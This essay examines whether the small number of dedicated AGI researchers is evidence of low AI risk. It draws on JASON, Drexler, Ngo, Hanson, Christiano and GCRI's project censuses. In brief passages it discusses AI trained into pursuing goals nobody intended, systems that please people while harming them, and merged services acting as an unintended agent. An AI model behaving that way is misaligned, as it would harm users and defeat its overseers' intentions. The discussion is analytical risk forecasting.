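# Predicting AI risk from what AI researchers work on

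## The argument that few AGI researchers means little risk

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers have mainly worked on specific problems, such as recognising objects in photographs, translation, robotics, planning and games. Only a small minority has tried to build a machine with the general mental abilities of a person. Some people who doubt that AI poses a grave danger argue that, because the frightening scenarios involve general intelligence and hardly anyone works on it, the danger is slight, or at least a long way off. This is the headcount argument. It is part of a wider question about which measurements of AI today give fair warning of what AI will be able to do later.

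The clearest official statement of the argument is in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, a January 2017 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. The Department of Defense wanted the group's advice on where to invest in AI. The panel described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a branch of the field, "small as measured by numbers of researchers or total funding", that was far more famous among futurists, science-fiction writers and the public than its size or success would suggest. It recommended only a modest investment in AGI and thought AI that assists people was much more promising. The panel also wrote that fears of existential threats did not match the fastest-moving research in the field, but came from dire predictions about "one small area of research within AI". That passage appears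 in a Motherboard news story from the same month, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

JASON claimed that AGI research was both small and slow, and only the first claim is about the number of researchers. Motherboard reported that the panel's briefings were all unclassified and mostly from academics, so it was harder for the panel to learn about work inside companies, and it couldn't learn about secret work.

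Three months earlier, the White House had published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The Council saw a "broad chasm" between the AI of the day, which handled specific applications, and general AI. It said that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding these narrower systems had made little headway. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy, though it did favour research on longer-term capabilities. This argument doesn't depend on how many people were working on general AI, but the two statements still support each other, since a problem that looks hopeless attracts few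 researchers.

Such views were common in 2016. Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI, and that successes on narrow problems such as the board game Go had misled the public. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that AI worked well only in specialised domains. Both submissions appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

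The headcount argument is seldom made on its own. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts about three dozen objections to AI risk into six groups, and none of them concerns the number of people working on AGI. The closest is the objection that no obvious path leads from current AI to AGI. Anyone testing the headcount argument therefore has to reconstruct its steps and define a few terms.

### Terms

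AGI, broadly, is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do, but definitions differ. JASON wrote of machines that can perform any task a human might do, while RAND (2025), a policy research institute, requires only that AI match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. OpenAI's charter, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, also uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", but adds that the systems must be highly autonomous. JASON also connected AGI with long-term goals and purposive behaviour, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The choice of definition affects how many people count as AGI researchers. For example, an engineer who hopes to automate most office work is one by RAND's definition but perhaps not by JASON's.

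Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or choosing which advertisement to show. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks. A familiar example is a large language model, which learns from text and can then translate, summarise, answer questions or write programs. A general-purpose model is not necessarily AGI, because it may still fail at much of what people do.

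A model here is a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The National Science and Technology Council compared a model to a box with knobs on the front. Training means turning the knobs automatically, over and over, until the box's outputs score well against some objective. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scaling means improving a model with more training compute, data and parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged.

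A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The Council's example was a well-known image-recognition contest on which people have an error rate of about 5%. The best AI entry's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software.

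### Five premises

To get from "few researchers pursue AGI" to "the risk is low", one needs something like the following.

1. Danger requires general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires people who aim at it.
3. The labels of research subfields show who those people are.
4. The amount of effort limits the rate of progress.
5. The division of effort will last.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows well enough, because few people are working towards the only dangerous kind of AI, their small number keeps progress slow, and that number will stay small throughout the period the prediction covers. But each premise is a substantial claim about the world, and counting AGI researchers doesn't establish any of them.

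The claim that danger requires general intelligence would be true if every ability that could do severe harm depended on breadth. A program could not then, for instance, break into a power company's computers without also understanding people and institutions about as well as a person does. Much of the writing on AI risk encourages this idea. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) says that many scenarios about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people intended, assume at least human-level AGI. It also suggests ways that existing and near-term systems could add to existential risk from other sources. Critch and Krueger went further in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), arguing that increasingly capable AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully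 general reasoning.

"Conceivably" is a weak word, and someone could accept all of this and still think that most of the danger lies with general systems, which would preserve a softened version of the premise. But if specialised AI can be dangerous too, the large majority of researchers who ignore AGI no longer support the headcount argument, because some of them are working on possible hazards.

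The argument depends most on its second premise, that general intelligence requires people who aim at it. This would hold if generality were a separate engineering problem, with its own theories and methods, that nobody would solve by accident while working on something else. In 2016 there were decent grounds for thinking so. The National Science and Technology Council explained in a footnote that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so it was infeasible to extend any single solution to general intelligence. If so, even a thousand successes in narrow AI would produce only narrow programs. Meanwhile, the people who did want generality were often building something quite different. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), an online guide to the AGI field that the computer scientist Pei Wang has kept since 2007, includes among the field's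 projects several "cognitive architectures", designs for a whole mind in which memory, reasoning, learning and perception fit together from the start.

The premise fails if a method developed for ordinary purposes gains many abilities as it is scaled up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that some people expect a few more years of scaling to produce AGI, while others believe that fundamentally new approaches are necessary. By 2021, Yampolskiy had already answered the "no obvious path" objection by saying that the best systems did not yet seem to be hitting limits, so long as developers could find the computing power for larger models.

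The word "aim" is also ambiguous. A company may try to build AGI by scaling methods that mainstream researchers developed for other reasons. Somebody is then aiming at AGI, so the premise still holds in the literal sense, but a small AGI subfield no longer implies slow progress, because the company can draw on everyone else's work. The headcount argument depends on the stricter claim that AGI, or whatever makes AI dangerous, can come only from dedicated AGI research with its own methods.

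A count of AI researchers by subfield is informative if those who want AGI say so, publish under that heading and attend its conferences. JASON defined AI operationally, as the work of computer scientists who identify with one or more established sub-disciplines: computer vision, language processing, robotics, search and planning, and a few others. The panel noted that the list was incomplete but said it covered the vast majority of AI researchers. The list does not include AGI, so someone who worked on language processing in the hope of reaching general intelligence would have been counted as a language researcher.

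The community that uses the AGI label is small, partly because of how it formed. By Wang's account, about 40 researchers attended its first workshop in 2006. Mainstream AI did not widely accept their outlook, so they started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and also formed a society. Wang still regards this work as distinct from machine learning and objects that many people now treat "AGI" and "large language model" as synonyms. His complaint about usage may be fair, but a census that follows his distinction could miss OpenAI, which, according to Scientific American, took a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019 for the declared purpose of building AGI. Counting projects instead of people has a different problem, since the largest AGI projects in a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had over 100 times the staff of the smallest.

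Even if the count is accurate, it bears on risk only if the amount of research effort limits progress. That would be so if general intelligence required a long series of separate discoveries, each taking years of skilled work, and if little of use came from outside. Plenty of research is like that, but the recent history of AI fits this pattern less well. The National Science and Technology Council attributed the wave of progress that began around 2010 to large amounts of data, better learning methods, and more powerful computers, which reinforced one another. Only the learning methods were mainly the work of AI researchers. The data came from online shops, social media, science and government. JASON's own report, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a field "jolted" by the "broad and unforeseen successes" of one component technology, multi-layer neural networks.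 Someone who had judged the promise of neural networks by the share of AI researchers working on them would presumably have been surprised too. The number of researchers may still matter, but other inputs can outweigh it.

The last premise is that the division of effort will stay roughly as it is, because a count describes one year and a forecast of risk covers ten or twenty. It might, if business incentives keep favouring specialised systems, as the writer Ramez Naam has argued. But it has changed before. According to Wang, AI began with human-comparable intelligence as its goal and turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s, before calls for general-purpose systems returned between about 2004 and 2007. The balance has shifted a good deal further since JASON reported. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write that over the last decade AGI has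 gone from far-fetched speculation to a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. Working for one of those organisations gives them an interest in the subject, but also puts them in a good position to know what such organisations are trying to do. A panel convened by the AAAI (2025) found that AI research was changing quickly in its topics, methods and community, and gave AGI its own chapter in the panel's report.

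Opinion has moved even among the kind of officials JASON was advising. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to consider what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million first-rate programmers. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national-security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, the median respondent's best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032. These opinions could be wrong about the date, but they still bear on the premise that few researchers work on AGI, because a field that officials expect to matter within six years is unlikely to stay short of people and money.

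### A better version of the argument

A defender of the headcount argument doesn't need all five premises to be strictly true. A more careful version could treat the number of AGI researchers as evidence of how the people best placed to judge the problem see it. Researchers like to work where progress is possible, and many of them would love to build AGI. If thousands of able people considered the problem and chose to work on something else, that is evidence that it was not yet tractable. JASON's observation that AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI" fits this reading well. If the problem did become tractable, many researchers would move to it, so the count would rise before the danger arrived. A low count would then mean that there was still time. This is a weaker conclusion than that AI is safe, but it may be enough for planning a research budget for the next few years.

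Barack Obama took a similar view in 2016. According to MIRI, he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show later generations that general intelligence was approaching, and the National Science and Technology Council collected researchers' suggestions for such signs.

This version of the argument has real force, because it treats the number of AGI researchers as an indicator, something measured now to predict a later capability or risk, without assuming that the current division of effort will last. It relies on two other assumptions, that researchers will move before results appear and that they will move into the category being counted. The history of neural networks casts some doubt on the first, because their successes surprised experts. The second depends on whether dangerous AI can come only from dedicated AGI research. If it can come from scaling a language model, the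 people doing that work may never call themselves AGI researchers.

### How far a low count can move an estimate

A small calculation shows how much depends on that question. The method comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who pointed out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. Then

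P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. In their illustration a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the disaster if it does. The true estimate is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

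The same formula applies to the headcount argument, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% before learning how many researchers pursue AGI. Let A be the claim that danger can come only from dedicated AGI research. If A is true, learning that the number is low cuts their estimate to 2%. If A is false because danger can also come from scaling other methods, the number is irrelevant and their estimate stays at 20%.

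Someone who finds the two possibilities equally likely should estimate the risk at 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. Someone who thinks scaling is nine times as likely to be right should estimate it at 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%, and has learned almost nothing from the count. The last column of the table gives the results assuming that nobody works on AGI and that the risk is then zero if A is true.

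| Credence that danger comes only from dedicated AGI research | Risk after a low count | Risk after a count of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% | 10% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

Whether there are few AGI researchers or none makes little difference in any row, but moving from one row to another can make a large one. A more careful census would therefore be much less useful than better evidence on how dangerous abilities arise. The count doesn't provide that evidence, because one would expect a small AGI subfield in 2017 on either view.

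Ord and colleagues accepted that, for risks in general, doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as easily as raise it. They replied that when an argument yields an extremely low figure, almost any alternative is higher. That reply doesn't apply directly here, because 2% is not extremely low. Doubt raises the estimate in this example because the person started at 20%. A person who started at 1% would find little to worry about whether or not the argument holds. The example also treats the other four premises as settled, which favours the headcount argument. Even so, getting the risk below 5% would take more than 83% confidence that danger can come only from dedicated AGI research.

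## Whether incentives keep AI specialised

Some people expect AI research to stay specialised because companies build what customers will pay for, and customers mostly want particular jobs done. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made this case in 2014 in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, writing that for lack of incentives "very little strong AI work is happening".

Naam's main evidence was the AI in use when he wrote. Google Search, which he thought was almost certainly the most profitable AI in the world, used separate techniques to rank pages, catch spam and match advertisements, and none of them was about to become sentient. He argued that making a machine sentient would take a research project of unknown length and cost, with no obvious benefit. He also thought people would not want a sentient machine, since a self-driving car with opinions might refuse to enter certain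 neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. Finally, he expected investors and universities to avoid the ethical problems, such as whether switching the machine off would be murder.

This conflates general ability (competence at many kinds of task), sentience (the capacity to feel) and having a will of one's own. Nearly all of Naam's examples count against sentience and wilfulness. He came close to making the opposite case about general ability. He expected plenty of demand for an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions and deal with other people for its owner, and he thought such a secretary could be "all artifice". He may well be right about that, but a secretary that could do most office work would count as AGI by RAND's definition, whether or not it felt anything.

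Two of Naam's points still stand after the separation. The first, that nobody was sure how to build such a machine, is about difficulty and has little to do with incentives. The second, that customers don't want machines that disobey them, is surely true, but developers don't always get what they or their customers want, and training can produce a system that pursues something nobody asked for. The headcount argument depends on the incentive to build generally capable systems being small, and it looks large.

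### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler made a much more careful case for specialisation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler accepted that AI would exceed people at practically everything, but doubted that it would take the form of an "AGI agent", a single system that improves itself and acts in the world on broad goals of its own.

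He started from how developers produce AI. Most AI in use at the time provided services such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. A service in this sense does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, though it could still become very capable. A translation system, for example, would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, perhaps more than any person has. But if developers trained it for quality and efficiency, it would use all of that knowledge to turn one text into another. The knowledge would not by itself lead it to make plans for the world.

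Drexler argues that a collection of bounded services could cover every task because some of them develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres and nothing suitable exists. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification, others propose designs, and others build the scheduler, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. No single service needs every skill, as long as the collection can keep adding skills. The scheduler can't develop AI and doesn't need to, because separate services do that, and those services don't need to be able to schedule operations.

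The same reasoning applies to AI development, which consists of tasks that people do. If AI gradually automates human tasks, it will automate these too, and better AI will speed up further AI development even if no program rewrites itself.

Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services, and noted that "comprehensive" means much the same as "general" in AGI, so, almost by definition, an AGI agent could offer nothing extra. Armies and companies want cars driven and spacecraft designed, and they gain little from combining those abilities in one self-directed machine. Keeping them separate also lets engineers test components one at a time and use independent systems to check one another's work. In *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) compared this with physical technology. Engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun as three machines,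 without having to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body as evolution did.

Drexler's model supports the premise that research will stay specialised, but it weakens the headcount argument. If he is right, ordinary AI development would produce superhuman ability across nearly all tasks even if dedicated AGI research remained a fringe interest for decades. A count of AGI researchers would then give no warning. Drexler suggested watching the automation of AI research as a leading indicator.

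Drexler did not think a world of services would be safe either. Criminals and hostile states could use them. Services could disrupt employment, privacy and military security, or please people while harming them, as addictive games already do. Several services working together might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. People could also use advanced services to build the AGI agents that Drexler considered unnecessary. He hoped such agents would arrive late, in a world that already had powerful services to help contain them. He thought somebody would probably build them unless actively prevented, because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. This matters for Naam's argument too, since it means people may build something without a good commercial reason.

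### Would the services stay separate?

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted much of this. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He summed up his doubts about what would happen next as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

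One problem is that many tasks are hard to divide between services. Ngo gave the example of writing his own essay, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had formed that impression through reading and conversation and revised it as he went along, and he couldn't see how one service would hold it while another did the writing. People also use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, it would be cheaper to build those once, in a single system, and cheaper still if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining.

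Ngo also expected pressure to remove people from the process. If one AI gives strategic advice that a chief executive can't improve on, and another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The separate systems might then merge into one that makes decisions in pursuit of something like shareholder value. Drexler argues in his report that strategic decisions differ from split-second ones, because speed matters less, people can evaluate the advice, and those in charge will want to stay in charge. He seems right that executives will want to stay in charge, but his argument is less convincing on whether competition will let them.

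*How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, compares the question of whether AI will stay specialised to an old question about how large firms grow. Marx expected capitalism to end with a few giant monopolies, and most scholars now think he was wrong. Economists find that a firm does better to make something than to buy it when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought AI services would follow a similar pattern, with a big "lump" only where splitting up the work was costly. He suspected that Drexler's critics were repeating the mistake of people who overestimated how easy it is to build huge firms, or huge programs with little internal structure.

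Hanson quoted two of those critics. Rohin Shah drew the opposite lesson from recent AI, because single systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had beaten more structured designs in vision and language. Peter McCluskey estimated that having people check each step of a cancer research programme might delay a cure by hours to months. He wasn't sure the delay would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent instead, but the example came close enough to unsettle him.

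Experience gave some support to both sides. Ngo later observed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI had met several of its "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Specialised methods can evidently achieve a lot. But in Hanson's framework the outcome depends on costs, and nobody in early 2019 had good figures for whether it costs less to build general abilities once or specialised ones many times.

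### One large bill or many small ones

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build what he called "prosaic AGI", meaning AI that could replicate human behaviour but was built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would apply far more computing power to existing machine learning, with a good deal of tinkering. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, mainly because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years compared with approaches that required researchers to understand how to think.

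He also described an incentive that Naam had missed. If organisations run by learning systems trained to maximise profit outcompete those run by people, owners will want such systems for the profits, even if none of them wants a machine with a will of its own. Anyone who holds the systems back for safety's sake will lose ground to those who don't.

Whether it pays to build a general system can be put in a simple formula. Let C be the cost of training a special model for one task from scratch, F the cost of training a general-purpose model, and a the cost of adapting that model to one task. For n tasks, separate models cost nC and the general route costs F + na. The general route is cheaper when

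n > F / (C − a)

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), a forum post about what Drexler had overlooked, gives an extreme example. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately, but $999 billion to train a general model and $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Both approaches cost the same for one task, but the general model is cheaper for two or more. Automating a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion separately and about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

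A less generous example shows that the result depends on how well skills carry over between tasks. In the table, which uses invented figures, a specialised model costs 1 unit and the general model costs 10. Adapting the general model costs 0.1 units per task if skills carry over well and 0.9 if they carry over badly.

| Number of tasks | Separate models | General model, skills carry over well | General model, skills carry over badly |
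|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| 12 | 12 | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 910 |

With good transfer, the general model pays for itself by the twelfth task. With poor transfer it takes more than a hundred tasks, and with no transfer it never does. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council described a situation close to the last case, in which each problem seemed to need its own methods. Naam and Drexler both wrote before experiments with large language models showed how much transfer was possible.

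A firm has to pay F before earning anything, so only a few rich firms can take part. Once they have paid it, many tasks become cheap to automate at about the same time. The forum post concludes that automation could arrive more or less all at once, contrary to Hanson's expectation, though it accepts that models become general gradually. On this view, slow progress on a hundred separate tasks is poor evidence about how soon a general model will be able to do them.

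The formula leaves out the cost of running a model after training. A large general model is expensive to run, and a company that only wants translation doesn't need one that could also manage a business. So developers often specialise a general model after training it. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of one task, and then compress it as far as they can.

### What developers built

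Drexler reviewed his own forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but large language models had shown that one general technology could provide many different services. He added that general systems acting as agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them. But he saw no persuasive case that anyone needed a powerful unitary agent, and suspected that people wanted to build one partly because of institutional inertia and bragging rights.

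Drexler was right about much of the structure around the models. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) reported in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. IBM's *What are compound AI systems?* gives the example of ChatGPT, some versions of which combined a language model with an image generator, a tool for running code and separate models that filtered out harmful content. By February 2026, Anthropic was offering teams of cooperating agents with its Claude Opus 4.6 model, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche*. Drexler went further in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, writing that systems of many components had become dominant. He is not a neutral judge of this, but these products suggest a shift in the same direction.

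His expectation that AI would increasingly develop AI has also held up. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, writes that AI systems are starting to build themselves and that the industry, which once distinguished itself by its search for general intelligence, has converged on coding and AI research. This is a kind of specialisation, but it gives a sceptic little support, because Reed reports that almost the default story in the industry is that general superintelligence will follow soon after AI research is automated.

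Drexler was wrong about the base on which specialised models are built. Developers still release such models. The Information reported in November 2025 that the Chinese start-up MiniMax had built its M2 model primarily for coding and agents, and the blog jdinkla describes a coding model that Microsoft released in June 2026. But M2 is a large language model, and it has much more in common with a general chatbot than Google Translate had in 2019 with a Go program.

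People disagree about how far this counts against Drexler. In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader argued that AI could have become a modular economy of services but plainly hadn't, since three big laboratories had three big models whose copies shared the same memories and largely the same values. The post's author replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was still a bounded service and that its copies weren't plotting together as one entity. Both points seem fair, but sharing a base model does weaken one of Drexler's safety arguments. He relied on independent systems to check each other, and systems adapted from the same model may share its faults.

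Commercial incentives have kept many products specialised but have made the underlying models general. A survey of the people who build coding assistants, translation tools and medical chatbots would still show a field divided among many narrow purposes, but much of their work may rest on a few models from companies that say they are trying to build AGI.

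## Counting projects, researchers and papers

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72. Both numbers are tiny compared with the rest of AI research, which is roughly the premise of the headcount argument. But both depend heavily on what the researchers decided to include.

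### The two censuses

Both censuses used only public information. For the second, Fitzgerald and colleagues read three years of the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, searched the web and scholarly databases by keyword, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first. They also searched Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, neither of which Baum had used in 2017. To be listed, a project had to call itself an AGI project or be trying to build something that counts as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to show some activity between 2018 and 2020, though an updated website was enough.

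Most of the apparent growth came from a more thorough search. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been active in 2017, and the researchers concluded that at least 70 projects had existed then. Using only the 2017 search methods, they would have found 13 new projects instead of 39, for a total of 46. They judged that the field had changed little in three years. They gathered most of their data between June and September 2020, just after OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without special training for each.

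Counting projects gives one person's hobby the same weight as a team of more than 100 full-time staff. Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects into size bands, so we can roughly estimate the total staff. The staff per project in the table is a guess from within each band, with 100 for the largest.

| Size of project | Number of projects | Assumed staff per project | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
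| Small (up to about 5) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Small to medium (5–15) | 23 | 10 | 230 |
| Medium (15–30) | 13 | 22 | 286 |
| Medium to large (30–50) | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| All | 72 | | 1,086 |

DeepMind and OpenAI were two of the four large projects. Together they made up less than 3% of the projects and, on these assumptions, about 18% of the staff. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were trying to simulate brains. Weighting by staff is therefore only a limited help, because it raises the brain simulations as much as the companies that later built leading language models.

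Fitzgerald and colleagues knew about this problem. They wrote that a project's capacity to build AGI mattered more than its size. But capacity depends on talent, money, computing power and whether the technical approach works, and AGI experts disagreed about which approaches would work. In 2020, a reader who expected AGI to come from brain simulation would have drawn very different conclusions from the same list than one who expected it to come from large neural networks.

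The census also left out most of the people working on neural networks, because it excluded projects that only did deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were far too many such projects to examine one by one, and including them would have shown only that "there is a lot of active deep learning work". The researchers noted that some people expected deep learning to lead to AGI and others thought it fundamentally limited. Excluding these projects was a sensible way to keep the survey manageable, but the total of 72 therefore isn't evidence that few people were working on methods that might lead to AGI.

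The rule could miss research groups such as Google Brain, which the census classed as a narrow AI group although some of its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. Google later merged Google Brain with DeepMind, according to notes on company staff from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A new census using the same rules would presumably count the former Google Brain staff as part of an AGI project, even those whose daily work had not changed.

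### What researchers publish

Papers are easier to count than projects, and there are many more of them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, downloaded all 1.84 million articles then on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. They picked out the AI papers and estimated what each was about using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together. Then they measured how diverse the field was.

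One of their three measures, the Rao–Stirling index, takes every pair of topics and multiplies the share of work on each by the distance between them:

D = sum over all pairs of p₁ × p₂ × d

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two topics' shares of the work, and d is the distance between the topics, which is large if they seldom appear in the same paper. If a field divides its work equally between two topics at a distance of 1, its diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If 90% of the work is on one topic, its diversity falls to 0.09.

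On this index, and on a simpler measure of how evenly researchers spread their work, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, even as the number of papers grew rapidly. The third measure, which ignores how much work each topic receives, changed somewhat differently. Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning and the computing hardware it needs, while academics did relatively more on health, law and ethics. The contrast was less clear between individual organisations. The difference was often statistically weak after adjustment for the number of papers, and some of the narrowest institutions were universities such as MIT and Stanford.

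Klinger and colleagues worried that the field would commit too early to a flawed technology. Their findings also matter to the headcount argument, because more and more people working on separate problems, such as translation, photographs and advertising, were using the same family of methods. If those methods can produce general abilities, anyone who improves them may be contributing to AGI, whatever problem they are trying to solve.

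The same study shows how category labels can mislead. Authors on arXiv choose a subject category for each paper. Topics typical of the "Artificial Intelligence" category declined over the years because that category leaned towards older methods that represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Topics typical of "Neural and Evolutionary Computing" also declined after 2010, during the neural-network boom. Klinger and colleagues suggest that researchers were developing many of the new techniques in application areas such as vision and language. Someone who used that category to track neural-network research could have concluded that interest was fading.

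Paper counts also understate the role of companies in building models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 academic papers and 1,425 industry papers about foundation (general-purpose) models, though Google and Microsoft each published more than any university. But companies made all ten of the largest models in 2023, according to earlier research cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). That paper also reports that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. A university group that tests a published model for weaknesses might produce as many papers as the company team that trained it.

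Company research has also grown quickly when measured by published papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of AI papers written only by company researchers roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024, then grew by another 20% in 2025. But paper counts leave out research that companies keep secret, a bias that Klinger and colleagues acknowledged in their own data. This probably affects counts for frontier developers most, the companies training models at or near the highest level of ability, because their methods are worth the most to competitors.

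Since about 2024, AI itself has made paper counts harder to interpret. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and two years to double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make research faster and easier. On October 1, arXiv temporarily capped each submitter at two new papers a month while it works out a better policy. It still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

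The growth was much faster in AI. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, writes that submissions to arXiv's "Artificial Intelligence" category rose more than sixfold in the same two years. The category's share of all submissions must therefore have roughly tripled. Some of the growth may come from the same people writing more papers, or from researchers in other fields who have started to use AI, so it doesn't show that six times as many people were doing AI research.

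Rule changes also distort the figures. The cap mostly limits prolific authors, including people who put their names on a large group's papers. Before the cap, arXiv had already stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, The Decoder reported. A fall in the number of papers on a topic could now reflect a change in moderation.

### Who is trying to build AGI now

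Whatever the exact numbers, AGI is no longer a fringe pursuit among the largest AI companies. GCRI's 2020 census already included OpenAI and DeepMind, but its only project from Meta (then Facebook) was a research programme called CommAI. Meta set up a division called Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, is named after its goal. Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI, tends to write of powerful or transformative AI instead of AGI, so a search for "AGI" could miss it.

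It is harder to say how many people work for these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic report staff numbers only sporadically, so Epoch AI has to estimate the current figures. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* reports that staff numbers have been at least doubling every year at some frontier companies. A company that had 100 employees in 2020 and doubled its staff every year would have 6,400 in 2026, about six times the estimate above for all 72 projects combined.

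Many of those employees would not be researchers. Sales and related jobs make up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI, which cautions that job openings are a poor guide to existing staff. Totals are also hard to compare between companies, because OpenAI's includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside Google DeepMind.

The number of AGI researchers depends on who counts as one. A strict definition includes only people who study general intelligence as such, and they may still be few. A looser definition would include everyone who helps to train a general-purpose model at a company that wants to build AGI. An even looser one would add the academics whose methods those companies use.

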